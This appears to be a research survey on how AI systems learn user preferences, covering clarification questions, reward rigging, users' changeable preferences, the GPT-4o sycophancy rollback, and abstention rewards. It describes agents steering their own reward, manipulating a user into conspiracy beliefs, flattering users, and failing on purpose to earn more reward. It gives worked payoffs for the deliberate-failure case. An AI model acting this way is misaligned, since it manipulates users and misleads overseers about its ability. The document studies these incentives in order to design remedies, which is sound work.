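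In a household simulation, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Even a system that asked at every opportunity scored about 6 percentage points lower than REVOIR, so asking more questions doesn't guarantee a better result. Part of REVOIR's lead may also come from how it tracks what the user might want.

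If the user can easily correct a wrong answer, an agent can also gain information by acting first. In that case, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and in a small-model test it needed less clarification in total, counting corrections, than the other methods. This works for an answer on a screen, but not for an action that nobody can undo.

REVOIR plans only one question ahead. If the best choice depends on both the user's budget and their dates, and neither answer alone would change it, REVOIR assigns no value to asking about either. All its tests used simulated users, although human judges agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

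### Training models to ask

Language models don't reliably ask for clarification when they should. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models that process images and text to request clarification when they were unsure which object a description meant. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or turn it into a suitable request. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, since reasoning models in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests asked very few questions at higher effort settings. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one cause is standard training, which discourages questions by rewarding single responses.

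*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards a model for what its questions uncover. M R, Cherep and colleagues take a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 details, and rewrite the rest as a short request. The model questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own version for an image generator. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers. Training subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the distortion GRPO can cause.

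The table shows the share of hidden details that Qwen3-8B recovered for 78 test images. When questions were allowed, it had one per hidden detail, and a simulated user answered all of them.

| | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Training evidently improved the model's questions but not its guesses. It didn't teach the model when to stop asking, because the number of questions in training was fixed. When the model could choose how many to ask, it averaged about two fewer questions than there were hidden details, and recovered less. Its questions were also 22 to 37 words longer than before, so counting questions understates the effort they require.

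In a study of 456 sessions, 76 participants tried to recreate a photograph by describing it and answering the assistant's questions. With the trained model, they got significantly closer to the photograph, answered fewer questions and spent less time. The assistant kept offering questions, up to a limit of 15, until the participant chose to stop. The study therefore shows that people benefit from better questions, but it did not test whether the model can judge when another question would waste their time.

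The reward also counts every hidden detail equally. M R and colleagues give the example of a family breakfast scene, where the table matters more than the food if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Their training method can teach a model which details people often leave out, but not which ones matter most to a particular user.

The right number of questions also depends on the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared methods by accuracy − α × the number of questions and corrections, where α is how much accuracy the user would give up to avoid one of them. If a second question would raise expected accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85, the assistant should ask it when α = 0.02 but not when α = 0.1. REVOIR did best in a small-model test for nearly every α above zero, after they chose its most suitable settings for each value. An assistant that doesn't know α has to estimate it, and asking the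 user about it adds another question.

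## When the agent can change the standard it is judged by

An agent may be able to increase its reward by changing the standard it is judged by, without doing better work. If the reward follows the user's preferences, the agent may gain by making the user easier to please. For example, an assistant that estimates how much a user minds being questioned can ask questions so tedious that the user would rather accept a guess. An agent may also gain by appearing less able if its reward follows its measured ability.

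### Steering what the reward turns out to be

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. In the paper's example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, so the child asks one parent and adopts the answer. The banker reward is easier to earn, so the child gets 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

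Let h be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after that history. The process is "uninfluenceable" if some rule P(R | μ), which links rewards to environments μ, satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

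The weaker condition concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is "unriggable" if, from any point g in the interaction,

Σ P(h | g, π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may affect which reward it ends up with, but it can't shift the average towards an easier one.

Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the parents would say.

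| Parents' answers | Average reward after asking the mother | Average reward after asking the father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
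| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. But if they answer independently, they may disagree, and then the right career depends on which parent the child asks rather than on any fact about the world.

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets 10. Suppose asking her now lowers the score by 1 under both rewards. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. But asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker reward (10 instead of 9) and the doctor reward (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make one.

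Unriggable processes can still create bad incentives. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to get that reward if the other side wins instead. Rewarding a white win and rewarding a black win each still have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

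Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward after every history, so both lead to the same best behaviour. The theorem applies to the chess player, so an agent can lose on purpose even when its reward depends only on facts. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from steering its reward, but the designer can still link the wrong rewards to the facts.

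### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their analogy, the reward is written in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. Formally, the designer picks a default policy and uses the reward that the process would have produced under that policy.

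They tested this in a small grid, where money to the north is worth 10 under the banker reward and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 under the doctor reward. Each step costs 0.1. The father stands closer to the agent than the mother does. An agent that asks neither parent gets the average of the two rewards. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. In the first two rows of the table, the agent knows in advance what each parent will say.

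| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Score by its own reward | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

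The ordinary agent asks a pointless question in the first row and avoids a useful one in the second. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the money or the stethoscope when it already knows what the mother would say.

### Users whose preferences change

Most methods for learning a user's preferences assume that those preferences are fixed. In an assistance game, for instance, the human's θ never changes, so the robot can learn about θ but not change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its version of the MDP, θ stands for everything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the state. A single action can therefore have several rewards, one for each θ.

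In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob objects at first, so he scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every further one at +100. Over three steps, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by influencing him and 0 by leaving him alone. No policy is best by both Bob's initial and later standards, so someone has to decide which standard counts. The paper compares eight ways of deciding.

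| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Pays for converting Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Pays for converting Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up improvements the system could have helped with, and can still reward unwanted influence |
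| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence on θ allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and the system may still influence the person away from that version |
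| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Nothing the system does can alter the initial reward, so it is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, but the system may still change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one and to continue, even though he rates each further step at −10. Maximising the initial reward also entrenches the preferences the person started with. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would steer him back to those beliefs each time he began to recover.

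Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help. A system with a short horizon can't carry out slow manipulation and may not have time to benefit from it. But it also ignores delayed harms, such as users losing trust after too much clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

These small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every version of the person and how each would come about, so better estimates of preferences wouldn't remove the difficulty. A better formula might not remove it either, because they show that the numbers in Bob's example also fit other stories, including some where the influence seems welcome.

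### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the chatbot had begun to praise almost any idea a user suggested, even harmful ones.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that training uses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and that this update put too much weight on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal, adds that the new reward signal weakened the influence of other reward models.

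User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them). OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that the company went ahead because users who tried the update responded well, and calls this the wrong decision. Because the same kind of feedback had helped to train the model, the approval was a poor check on the training.

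Carroll and colleagues had described this risk a year earlier. When people judge completed responses, training resembles the final-reward objective, and a model can win their approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The GPT-4o case fits this account but doesn't establish that the model changed anyone's preferences, because ratings alone can't distinguish between two explanations. Users may simply have enjoyed the praise, in which case the ratings measured the wrong thing but the model didn't change what people wanted. Or the praise may have made users think better of their own ideas, and so of the response, which would be influence in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

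After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, offer more personalisation and add sycophancy tests to its release process. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it also increases the reward for flattery that slowly changes what satisfies them. Sycophancy tests are more useful against this second kind of flattery because they don't rely on users' approval. The episode involved one model in 2025 and doesn't show how much current models flatter their users.

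### Gaining by appearing less able

Several of the rewards for abstention depend on whether the model's own attempts succeed. KARL gives 1 for abstaining when no response in the group is correct, and the formula 1 − 2p from Pan and colleagues' TIAR also gives 1 when every attempt fails. A correct answer earns 1 as well, so a model that appears unable to solve a problem can earn as much as one that solves it. In BET, an abstention earns only 0.1 when no attempt succeeds.

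Suppose a model would get a question right 60 per cent of the time if it tried. The table shows the average reward per response in a group of eight, with 1 − 2p treated as an ordinary reward. The BET figures are for full-length attempts and leave out the rewards for brevity and accurate predictions.

| | KARL | 1 − 2p | BET |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight try | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| One fails on purpose and seven abstain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
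| All eight abstain | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |

Under the formula 1 − 2p, failing once on purpose earns more reward than honest effort unless the model's success rate is above 87.5 per cent. Under KARL's rule, the model does not need to fail at all, because a group of eight abstentions contains no correct answer. Under BET, a model that hides its ability loses most of the available reward.

Even a low reward for abstaining leaves an incentive to abstain on problems that the model rarely solves. Zhou and colleagues calculate that when the reward for abstaining is 0.1, a full-length attempt is worth more only if it succeeds more than 25 per cent of the time. For an attempt that uses a quarter of the allowed length, the threshold is 14 per cent. At a success rate of 20 per cent, a model averages a reward of 0.04 by always making full-length attempts and 0.1 by always abstaining. As with the 5 per cent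 problem described earlier, though, abstaining gives an advantage only once most of the other responses in the group are abstentions too.

These figures describe what would maximise the group's total reward, but GRPO credits each response only with its own reward. A response that fails on purpose gets the lowest reward in the group, and it lowers its own advantage further by raising what the abstentions earn. With seven abstentions under KARL, its advantage is about −2.65, compared with +2.65 for a correct answer. Ordinary GRPO therefore discourages deliberate failure. But an agent that planned ahead to maximise its total reward would have a reason to fail, and so might a model whose training credited it with the whole group's score.

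GRPO can still reach the bottom row of the table by drift, because under KARL and BET abstaining pays better as attempts become rarer.

The size of the incentive also matters for rewards that control effort and difficulty. Under Xiang and colleagues' length penalty, a model that failed on purpose would lose the reward of 1 for a correct answer to avoid a tiny penalty. In self-play where the solver's average reward is p and the proposer's is 1 − p, the two add up to 1 whatever the solver does. A model that plays both roles therefore gains nothing by solving fewer problems, unless training gives the proposer's reward more weight.

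### When nobody attempts the task

If all the responses in a group are abstentions, there is no success rate to measure. Pan and colleagues make their adjustment only when the group contains at least one attempt. Otherwise every abstention keeps a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing. TIAR therefore doesn't reward a group for abstaining every time, but it doesn't help the model start attempting answers either. KARL's rule gives every abstention in such a group a reward of 1. The model again learns nothing, although the average reward in the training log would be perfect.

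Zhou and colleagues point out that, without a safeguard, a question classed as unsolvable would stay in that category as long as the model kept abstaining. Their safeguard forces the model to attempt the question after it has declared that it will abstain but before it starts to reason. Training then uses the reasoning and answer as usual but ignores the overridden decision.

The forced attempt makes the model produce an answer, but can't make it try hard. Zhou and colleagues' check on their labels has the same limitation, because a model that failed 16 attempts on purpose would also fail the next eight. BET's reward for accurate predictions wouldn't expose deliberate failure, because a model that predicts zero success and then fails has predicted accurately.

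### What the remedies give up

One remedy is to measure the success rate before training and freeze it. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual method, with the original model as the default policy, and nothing the model does in training can alter the frozen rate. The drawback is that the rate goes out of date, as Wei and colleagues found, and Zhou and colleagues reject fixed labels for this reason. This drawback may be small when training adds little ability. After BET training, Qwen3-4B solved only five of the Omni-Math problems that it had failed in all 16 original attempts, though it had also learned to decline most of them. Freezing also preserves any error in the original measurement, including one caused by a model that was already holding back.

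Forced attempts keep the measurement current, but they use extra computing power because the model has to work on problems that it may have been right to decline. They suit mathematics, where a wrong answer in training harms nobody. An agent that books flights or deletes files can't safely attempt a task just to find out whether it would succeed, except in a simulation.

A smaller reward for abstaining weakens the agent's incentive to hide its ability, but also its incentive to stop when a problem is hopeless. When Zhou and colleagues halved the reward to 0.05, the success rate needed to justify a full-length attempt fell from 25 to about 21 per cent. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy in mathematics rose from 74.9 to 75.9 per cent, while its token savings fell from 57 to 45 per cent.

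The designer can record the user's preferences before the interaction and ignore later changes, as a user-conditioned reward with a fixed profile does. This protects users from being talked into new preferences, but it also overrules those who have sincerely changed their minds. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order some. Her recorded preference supports refusing, even though she now wants the food. Updating the record from time to time would let her change her mind, but it would also include any influence the assistant has had since the last update. For example, if the assistant has led a user to believe conspiracy theories, the updated record will include his new preference for more of them.

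The counterfactual method requires the designer to choose a default policy and to define terms such as "asking a parent" precisely enough for a machine to use. It also limits later corrections. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the agent runs, the process is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence those people. But a designer who removes that influence entirely can't correct a mistake in the reward once the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.
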